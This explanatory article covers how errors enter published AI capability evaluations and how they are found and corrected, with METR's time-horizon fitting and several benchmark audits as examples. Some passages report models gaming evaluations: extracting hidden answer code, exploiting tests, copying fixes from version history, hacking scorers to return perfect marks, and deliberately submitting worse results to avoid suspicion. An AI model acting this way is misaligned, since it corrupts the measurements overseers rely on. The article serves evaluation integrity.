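# Correcting errors in published AI capability evaluations

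## What a published capability result is and how it can be wrong

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The organization that runs the test (the evaluator) may be the company that trained the model (the developer) or an outside body, and it publishes the result as a score or an estimate. For example, the evaluator might report that a model answered 61% of a set of physics questions correctly, or that it can finish programming jobs that take a skilled person five hours. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems (tasks) with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare models.

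Some published figures are wrong because, for example, an answer key contains a mistake or a program counts the same thing twice. The error isn't visible in the figure itself. A correction is the change an evaluator makes to the published result to fix such an error. Knowing how these figures are produced helps in making a correction or judging someone else's.

### From task to headline

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, produces one of the most closely watched figures in the field. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors and AI researchers poring over its chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tailing off. The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. (A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.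 It usually finishes much faster. The two hours are the human's.)

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the figures are published, describes a full run. Well before a new model arrives, people write the tasks and the means of marking them. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January as Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable time, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, only five have a measured human time.

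When a model comes in, METR needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it through a task. Staff try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix whatever makes the model fail for silly reasons. This is elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance out of it. Then they launch six independent runs of every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. In theory that takes a day. In practice the infrastructure breaks, or a task turns out to need repair, and METR restarts runs. (A March note by METR (2026) on its statistical model puts the usual number of attempts at eight. Practice may simply have varied, but anyone trying to reproduce a particular figure would want to know which number applied to it.)

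A grader marks each attempt right or wrong. Graders can be answer keys, test code, other models or people; METR's tasks are scored automatically. Evaluators then check for cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change any marks. For some models, this step greatly affects the result. METR (2026), summarizing its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallowed as cheating. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold, and the resulting horizon depended heavily on how the reviewers treated those attempts.

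What remains is a table of passes and failures, which METR turns into a single figure by fitting a curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's predicted chance of success on it. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *β* that best match the model's record, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

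METR then posts the estimate and adds a dated line to the page's list of updates. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Others then reuse the estimate. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI takes the horizons on its *METR Time Horizons* page directly from METR's analysis.

### Five ways in

An error can enter through the tasks, the grading, the run, the analysis or the report.

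Faulty tasks are the most familiar problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory. The physicists found that 29 of the questions needed repair to stay in the set. After this review, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure.

The same audit gives an example of a grading error. Asked for the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6), and the grading program gave it zero, although the answer key's √6P/18 is the same quantity. Even very small pieces of code can cause grading errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a pattern for extracting the answer letter from a model's reply that accepted any standalone capital letter, including the pronoun "I". It produced errors of 32 to 41 percentage points and an apparent 48-point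 gap between two scaffolds, one of which happened to elicit longer replies. The study's main pipeline had a second check that caught the problem.

The run can go wrong even when the tasks and marking rule are sound. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). One general-purpose scaffold often ended its customer-service conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so the leaderboard recorded about half its attempts as failures without grading them. When Liu graded those attempts, the scaffold's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, closing its 13-point gap with a specialised scaffold.

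The analysis can contain errors, such as the stray term in METR's curve-fitting code whose removal in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The report can also be wrong even when all the work behind it is right. When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, but METR's own figure was about seven months.

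These labels overlap somewhat (Liu files the HAL case under grading, which is also reasonable). They're useful mainly for identifying which step to redo. The evaluator can usually fix an analysis error by recalculating from stored data, but correcting a bad answer key takes an expert, and fixing a broken run may require running the model again, which isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

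For four of the audit's six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which the grader had marked every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts wrong, so they could not have found wrong answers marked right. The audit therefore can't show that benchmarks generally understate what models can do, as the physics results might suggest. Undetected cheating also inflates scores.

In all of these cases, nothing looked broken. HAL's cost column listed $149.98 for one run of fifty airline tasks when the real cost was $74.99, because the software had counted nested records of the same model calls twice. Both figures are plausible for a run of that size.

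### Changes and complaints that are not corrections

A published number can move, or come under attack, without anyone having made a mistake.

METR's January release is an example of a re-estimate, a change that comes from new tasks, data or methods. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The old figures were sound, but they measured something slightly different, since METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different spread of difficulty. The release also included some corrections. METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing or easy to exploit, or because the scoring had errors. Its announcement didn't give a separate figure for the effect of these corrections.

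Sampling noise can also distort a result. A model doesn't solve the same tasks on every run, and its score depends on which tasks were selected. While changing its evaluation software, METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks in both the old and new systems, and got 122 minutes from one and 164 from the other. The second figure is a third higher, but a task-by-task comparison of the model's scores found no statistically significant difference. A reader who saw the two figures a month apart might well have suspected an error.

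Disputes about method cause the most confusion, because the critics also use the word "wrong". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real research work is far messier than METR's tasks and that models do much worse at it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the task times come from a small, unrepresentative group of people. Both may be right, and METR could accept much of this criticism without changing any figure on its page. Results can also differ without either being an error when the test conditions differ. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. Each figure is correct for its own scaffold and would be an error only if published as the result for the other.

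A workable test is whether a careful person who redid the work, keeping every choice the evaluator announced, would get the same number, allowing for chance. If not, the evaluator owes a correction. Someone who would get the same number but thinks it is the wrong thing to measure is disagreeing with the method.

The size of a change doesn't show whether it corrects a mistake or reflects a different reasonable choice. METR called the stray term in its code a clear mistake, and it moved the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the same note, METR tried other curves that it considered reasonable, and some of them lowered those horizons by up to 35%.

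### What a confidence interval covers

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval. To calculate it, METR draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve and records the resulting horizon. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon under Time Horizon 1.1 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

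The range gets very wide for stronger models because the suite has few tasks they can't do, which leaves the upper end poorly constrained. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. It quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

An error of 10 or 20% still makes a published figure wrong when the correct one lies inside an interval this wide, though the broad conclusion may hold. If Opus 4.5's 320 minutes included an extra hour because of a coding error, the correct result would be 260 minutes, well within the interval of 170 to 729. But every redrawn sample went through the same faulty code, so the interval measures only how much the figure could vary by chance. Adding tasks would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

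Errors undermine comparisons between models more easily than they undermine individual figures. Models are tested on the same tasks, and the same ones tend to be hard for all of them, so the uncertainty about which of two models is ahead is somewhat smaller than their separate intervals suggest, as one of the time horizon paper's main authors explained in a note for METR. A fault that affects one model more than another can therefore reverse their order while both figures stay well inside their intervals.

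METR's intervals also treat each task's human time as exactly known, although METR's March analysis found that only about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included, and the intervals widened by only 14%. A systematic error in the human times would have a much larger effect. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

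### Who can correct what

Developers publish results about their own models, often in a system card, the document that reports a model's evaluations at release. They also publish internal measurements. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Those tasks come from OpenAI's own work, so outsiders can question the figures but would struggle to recompute them.

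An outside evaluator controls its own analysis but not always the published text. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, the developer Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the version in Anthropic's system card. The same text appears in METR's own publication, which is the only copy METR can change by itself. Sometimes readers can't see the evidence either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

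Benchmark authors own the tasks and answer keys, so they can repair a question, but scores that other people computed with the old version don't change until those people recompute them. Leaderboards gather results from many models and depend on code from elsewhere. HAL's maintainers, for instance, can regrade their own rows, but the rule that let conversations end unmarked is in the underlying benchmark, TAU-bench, which has its own maintainers. Anyone who republishes results, as Epoch AI does with the time horizons, has to wait for the source to correct them.

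Accuracy matters beyond the rankings because developers tie safety measures to these figures. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and it plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check. METR's best guess for October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. That estimate is so close to the threshold that an error of the size METR fixed in March could change whether Anthropic appears to have crossed it.

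## How errors come to light

Evaluators can find errors by solving some of the tasks again, reviewing the attempts that the grader marked wrong, or reading the record of what the model did. A language model can do some of that reading. Outsiders can run the test, and readers sometimes spot mistakes in the published report. These methods find different errors, so a correction that relies on only one of them may produce another wrong figure.

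### Looking over the failures

People checking an evaluation for errors usually start by reading the failed attempts, because a strong model produces few of them and they include any correct answers that an overly strict grader marked wrong.

In late 2025, errors came to light in CORE-Bench evaluations on HAL, Princeton's agent leaderboard. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and must rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. The hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks and requires the model to install all the software itself.

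In late November 2025 the HAL team posted a CORE-Bench score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, using CORE-Agent, a scaffold it had built to test every model in the same way. A few days later Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the model, told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's own coding scaffold, Claude Code, and that the grader was rejecting some correct answers. The team spent three days checking. On December 3, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reported a score of 78% with Claude Code, and 95% once the team had fixed the grading by hand.

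Only the second step was a correction. The rise from 42% to 78% came with a change of scaffold, and the same automatic grader produced both figures. The remaining 17 points came from nine faulty tasks. In eight of them, the team read the model's answers and judged them correct. Some had failed because of the way the grader allowed for rounding. When the benchmark's authors built it, they ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their own results. By the standard formula, with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, that interval is

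$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,2}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \;\approx\; \bar{x} \pm 4.97\,s$$

If all three runs give exactly the same number, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, so an answer that differs in the tenth decimal place fails. Other tasks were worded so loosely that a sensible reading led to an answer marked wrong. The team removed the ninth task because the original paper's code downloads its data from a web address that no longer works.

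(The published counts don't quite add up. A score of 78% is 35 passes out of 45. Eight more would make 43, and dropping an impossible task would leave 43 out of 44, or 98%. The team reported two remaining failures, which is 42 out of 44. Perhaps one of the eight had already passed. It hardly matters here, but anyone rebuilding the figure would need a task-by-task list.)

These faults stayed hidden while models were weak. The best score was around 20% when the benchmark was built, and a model at that level rarely gets far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. The HAL team concluded that automatic grading had worked well up to scores of about 80%, but that human review was needed beyond that.

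As of May 2026, the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists its top entry, Claude Opus 4.5, at 77.78%, with "(95.5% w/ manual validation)" beneath it. The old 42.22% rows are still there, and a note at the top explains the change and declares the benchmark solved. No other row has a manually validated score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in second place with the same scaffold, still has its automatic score of 62.22%, although some of the faulty tasks presumably lowered its score too. For comparing the two models, 77.78% is therefore the more suitable figure, even though 95.5% is the better estimate of Opus 4.5's performance.

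### The passes nobody checked

In those eight tasks, the HAL team changed marks only from fail to pass, as any review that looks only at failures will do.

Let *s* be the published score, *f* the share of failures that should have been passes, and *g* the share of passes that should have been failures. The true score is

$$s(1-g) + (1-s)f$$

An evaluator who reviews only the failures learns the share of failures that were misgraded (*f*) but not the share of passes that were misgraded (*g*). If the published score is *s*, the evaluator reports a corrected score of *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, which is too high by *s* × *g*. For example, if the published score is 80%, and half the failures and 5% of the passes were misgraded, the true score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.86. The evaluator reports 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90, which is four points too high.

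Such a correction can even move the score in the wrong direction. In this example, if more than 12.5% of the passes should have been failures, the original 80% was already too high and the review raised it further. For a model that scores 95%, again with half its failures misgraded, the threshold is about 2.6%.

Bad passes can be much more common than that. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* cites GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make software run faster. Its creators found that over half of the solutions from OpenAI's o3, and all of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, exploited the test instead of doing the task.

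People review failures first because they find more errors per hour that way. In the example, reading 20 failures would turn up about ten mistakes, and reading 20 passes about one. Ansari and colleagues worked this way on four of their six benchmarks, and OpenAI chose problems that models often failed when it audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. This approach causes problems when someone adds up the errors it finds and uses the total to publish a corrected score.

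Checking a small random sample of passes is a safeguard that takes little work. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen passes and finds nothing wrong, then with 95% confidence *g* is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. This bound is 9.5% for 30 clean passes, 4.9% for 60 and 3% for 100. In the example, 30 clean passes would place the true score between 82% and 90%. Although wide, this range is entirely above the published 80%, so the evaluator would know that the score should go up. The range treats *f* as known and would be wider if the reviewer had read only some of the failures. If *g* is 5%, a sample of 30 will contain at least one bad pass about four times in five.

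Small samples often miss rare faults. If 1% of tasks have a wrong answer key, a random sample of 30 tasks will include none of them about three times in four. A recheck also achieves little if the reviewer only compares the model's answer with the key again.

### Solving the problems again

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems. A mathematician read every problem twice to check whether it gave a solver enough information and whether an automatic grader could mark the answer. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%) in some way, including 247 that it tagged as unsuitable for ordinary grading. Of the tagged problems, 115 required a proof, but the answer key held only a short phrase such as "Yes, proven". Others depended on a missing picture. One required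 the perimeter of a missing figure, and the grader marked GPT-5 wrong for responding with a request to see it.

They also found at least one undeserved pass. A problem asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in the question papers of a particular 2023 competition. Nobody could work that out without the papers, but GPT-5 answered correctly, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

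The team called the revised set Omni-MATH-2 and used it to test the grader. Omni-MATH came with Omni-Judge, a language model that compares a final answer with the key. The team had five models answer the 4,181 untagged problems and graded the answers with both Omni-Judge and a newer model, GPT-5 mini. Changing the grader altered the models' ranking and put Gemini 3 Pro first. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and set aside the cases where the benchmark was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different.

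That figure covers only the answers on which the graders disagreed, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. Disagreements made up about 8% of GPT-5's answers, and the errors this method could detect come to roughly 7% of all Omni-Judge's marks on them. If both graders made the same mistake, the mathematicians never saw it. GPT-5's overall score barely depended on the grader, so Omni-Judge's errors must have raised and lowered it by nearly equal amounts. The errors didn't cancel out for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, whose scores differed substantially between graders.

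In 14 of the 100 disagreements, the dataset was at fault, even though a mathematician had already read every problem twice. Eleven of these problems had a wrong or incomplete answer key. One asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key gives only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 had given a general condition that covers every pair. GPT-5 mini, which had been told to trust the key, marked this answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it right. The other three problems had ambiguous wording that the mathematicians noticed only when they tried to solve them.

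### Reading what the model did

A transcript records everything a model wrote and did during an attempt. It can show that the model reached a right answer by cheating or by luck, which a reviewer can't tell from the answer alone.

CORE-Bench shows how much reviewers can learn from transcripts. In June 2026 several members of the HAL team published a follow-up, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They used Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts for behaviour the reviewer has described in advance. They asked whether the answers in failed attempts were reasonable, whether the model had really reproduced the paper and done the right calculation in passing attempts, and whether, in any attempt, it could have copied the answer from a results file already in the repository. People then read the failed attempts and everything the tool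 flagged.

The December review had found nine faulty tasks. This review found 15 tasks with errors, including wrong answer keys and unsolvable tasks, and 20 that allowed a shortcut. These counts make it hard to assume that *g* was zero for the 95% figure, but they don't give its value, because a shortcut inflates a score only when a model takes it.

Nadgir and colleagues repaired or dropped the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, producing a 39-task version 1.1. The best models still scored close to the maximum, and Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent solved every task, so the revision did not overturn the claim that models had solved the benchmark.

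The explanation for Opus 4.5's jump looks shakier. On version 1.1 it scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, a gap of three tasks. In December the gap had been 36 points. The task set had changed, and the software and settings may have changed as well, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. But faulty tasks may account for some of what had looked like a difference between scaffolds. (Scaffolds can still matter a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with OpenAI's Codex CLI.)

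Transcript review misses errors that reviewers didn't think to look for, and some errors appear only in particular runs. The same team built a second set of tasks from other fields, such as physics and engineering, and cut it from 30 tasks to 24 after one round of transcript review. Failures in 12 further runs then revealed more errors, and the team removed another five tasks and regraded one.

Transcripts are also long, so evaluators often have a language model choose which ones people read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners, describes one such screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, mainly for signs that Mythos Preview had refused or held back. A researcher then reviewed the 20 cases that scored above a cutoff. In one, Mythos Preview had deliberately submitted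 a worse result than it could have, apparently to avoid suspicion of cheating. In two others, it had hacked the scoring system to return perfect marks. A poorly chosen cutoff can exclude cases like these, and evaluators can check for this by reading some of the transcripts that scored below it.

### Audits by language model

Language models can also inspect the tasks themselves, which is much cheaper than running them. Gabor tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. People had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the benchmark's authors had used a model to look for ways to cheat.

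Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered what the task required. Fifteen tasks got a 3 or lower. Gabor read all 15 and judged that ten had real problems and two were false alarms, but lacked the expertise to assess the other three. In the lowest-rated task, a model had to recover lost changes to a website from the project's version history. The finished files were in another folder, and the tests checked only the contents of the files, so a model could pass by copying them. In another task, the reference solution broke the task's instructions in a case that no test covered.

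This method works well for finding mismatches between instructions and tests, because the auditor can read both. It can't show whether any model got an undeserved pass, so it produces a list of repairs but no corrected score. It also covers only what the auditor asks about, which here was test coverage. Gabor disclosed a fellowship at Fulcrum, which makes an AI auditing tool, but anyone can check the public task-by-task notes.

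FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, combined an AI audit with expert review to check Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and only questions that the models got wrong went on to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions.

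This filter makes the exam hard, but it also selects for questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. About 19 of every 100 submissions got through. If 5 of every 100 submissions had a wrong key and the models almost never matched it, roughly a quarter of the questions that got through would have had wrong keys before human review. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

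FutureHouse checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. Its agent searched for published evidence on each answer, and independent experts also reviewed the questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50%, and left about 20% open to interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

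*Humanity's Last Exam* was revised in response and now includes a new check, which found expert disagreement of 18% on a health-focused subset of questions, or 25% with a counting method closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how many experts must disagree with an answer before it is counted as wrong. The difference affects how to interpret scores. If 29% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 71% on these subjects. If 18% are wrong, it will score about 82%. A score of 78% would look suspicious on the first estimate, because the model must have matched some of the wrong answers, but unremarkable on the second.

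A literature search can't settle a question that rests on unpublished research, which the exam's rules allowed, and the papers it finds may be wrong.

### Running the test again

Outsiders who rerun a test check every step of it, including steps that the evaluator never described. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), one of the two organizations behind Humanity's Last Exam, reran SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models try to fix problems in real software projects. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares its own results with the developers' figures.

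| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS with Codex CLI | CAIS with Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | not reported | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | not reported | 51.4% |

With OpenAI's scaffold, CAIS came within four points of every OpenAI figure. With the plain scaffold, Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 mini scored 16 points below OpenAI's figure. Anyone who had tried only Terminus-2 might have accused OpenAI of inflating its scores, so an outsider should match the scaffold before concluding much from a gap. Reruns are good for ruling out large errors but not much use for small ones. The three-point difference for GPT-5.4, for example, is about 22 of the 731 tasks and could come from settings or chance.

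CAIS also happened to find that models with unrestricted use of the command line could find the real fix in a project's version history or download it from the internet. CAIS blocked both routes in its own copy of the benchmark and warned that the official copy might still have them open. However, rerunning a benchmark with the same tasks and grader wouldn't reveal a wrong answer key, because the rerun repeats any mistakes in them.

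### Reports from readers

A single reader can expose an error by noticing that a document contradicts itself. In April 2026, a reader pointed out online that two charts in the Mythos Preview system card seemed to have reversed labels. The first showed results from Anthropic's test of whether models would go along with a false premise, such as a question about a theory that doesn't exist. The caption called the bars a "dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview had the highest, at 80.0%, but the text below described it as the model most likely to push back. In the second chart, the labels appeared to give Mythos Preview the highest rate of hallucination (making things up), while the text gave it the lowest. To check, the reader uploaded the card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to find problems with the charts, and it flagged both.

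A report like this depends on the document containing enough information to expose the mistake. If the text had repeated the caption's claim, few people outside Anthropic could have known it was wrong. Readers can sometimes find a mistake by checking the arithmetic. According to the same card, the researcher reviewed 20 flagged transcripts, but the card's breakdown of them adds up to 21.

It is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the labels. The card's April 8 changelog lists four changes, including the removal of a quote that had come from a different model, but none to the charts. That version still has the "dishonesty rate" caption. A third-party wiki, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, mentions another round of corrections on April 14 but doesn't describe them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of outside notes on the card, lists the 80.0% as an honesty rate, which is probably what Anthropic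 measured but the opposite of what the caption says.

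## Working out how far the result moves

An evaluator that finds an error has to work out what the result should have been. It can mark the existing attempts again, rerun the affected tasks, or keep the marks and redo the statistics. The type of error usually limits the choice. The methods also differ in cost, and each can add its own bias.

### Re-marking, rerunning and refitting

Re-marking takes only reviewers' time. The old and new scores come from the same attempts, so chance differences between runs can't explain any of the change. But those attempts took place under the faulty conditions, which matters most when a model cheated. The transcript may show that the model copied an answer, but not whether it could have solved the task honestly. A reviewer who marks the attempt wrong assumes the model couldn't have, so the corrected score is probably a little too low.

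Rerunning the repaired task shows how far the result moves, but it takes more model usage and staff time and introduces new random variation. Sometimes it isn't possible because the developer has withdrawn the model. Rerunning only the failed attempts can also inflate the score. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and fails 50. If the evaluator reruns only those 50, about 25 will pass, and the score will rise from 50% to about 75% even if the tasks had no faults. To avoid this, the evaluator can rerun every attempt at an affected task, including the passes, and replace all the old marks.

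Refitting the statistics needs no new attempts. METR's full analysis involves roughly 300,000 curve fits, according to its January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), but these take only computer time, and one change to the code updates every model's result. Refitting can't correct attempts that were marked wrongly. There are also usually several defensible ways to analyse the same data, and an evaluator who changes two or three of these choices while fixing a mistake can no longer tell how much of the movement came from the mistake. It's safer to fix the faulty step, leave every other choice as it was, and publish that result before trying anything else.

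### The penalty in METR's code

METR's correction of March 2026 was a refit. Each model's curve depends on its 50% time horizon *h* and its slope *β*, and gives a predicted chance of success *p* for each task. As METR explained in its March note, the intended method was to choose the *h* and *β* that make this total as large as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)\big]$$

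*S* is the model's pass rate on a task, and *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in that task's family. The total is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the curve fits the model's results.

Until March 3, METR's code maximised something slightly different:

$$C\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)\big] \;-\; \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

The extra term penalizes steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, a technique called regularization, to stop a small dataset from producing extreme estimates. METR had no such reason here and called including it a mistake. A larger *C* weakens the penalty, so METR fixed the problem by raising *C* from 10 to 100,000. The term is still in the code because leaving it there was simpler, but it no longer has any practical effect.

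The penalty made every curve shallower. Because it applied only to the slope, the fitted curve still had to predict the right overall number of passes (after weighting), so in effect it tilted around a point in the middle of the tasks. Tilting a curve this way moves its 50% and 80% marks further from that point. A strong model passes more than half of its attempts at that point, so its 50% mark lies among longer tasks and the penalty raised its 50% horizon, while a weak model's 50% mark lies among shorter tasks and its horizon fell. The 80% mark lies among shorter tasks for almost any model, so the penalty generally lowered 80% horizons.

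Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured at the time, makes a good worked example. Its corrected 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. METR's note gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes after an adjustment that raised it by 9%, so the unadjusted figure is about 70 minutes. The formula for the 80% horizon then gives the slope:

$$70 \approx 719\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \approx 0.59$$

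The curve is shallow, so the predicted success rate rises from 50% to 80% only when tasks are about ten times shorter. On a four-hour task, the curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 66% chance of success.

Suppose a penalty flattens the slope to 0.5 and the curve pivots at four hours (chosen only for illustration). The 50% horizon rises to nearly 15 hours, and the 80% horizon drops to about 55 minutes. For a weak model that passes 35% of ten-minute tasks, flattening the slope from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the 50% horizon from 3.6 minutes to 2.9, and the 80% horizon from 21 seconds to 11. METR's real results followed the same pattern, including a larger effect on the 80% horizons of earlier models.

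In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. The corrected figure is 17% lower, close to the 20% that METR gave as the largest change for recent models.

### Checking for other mistakes

After finding one mistake, METR wondered whether there were more, so it tried other ways of analysing the data. The table shows how some of them affect Opus 4.6's result. The figure for a shared slope is calculated back from an adjusted figure in METR's note.

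| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes set to passes | about 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Task lengths adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, lengths adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Changing failures on short tasks to passes can only improve a model's record, yet it cuts the 50% horizon by a quarter, again because of the slope. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fit penalizes these failures heavily, which produces a shallower curve that gives them a higher probability. There are no tasks over 30 hours to keep the curve low at the other end. Without the short-task failures, a steeper curve fits, and it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly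 doubles, to over two hours.

METR therefore tried curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that no prediction exceeded 99.5%. Others followed the data without assuming a particular formula. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The curve with one slope shared by all models predicted them best. That is a good argument for changing the method, but the change would be a re-estimate, because METR had chosen to give each model its own slope and its code did so.

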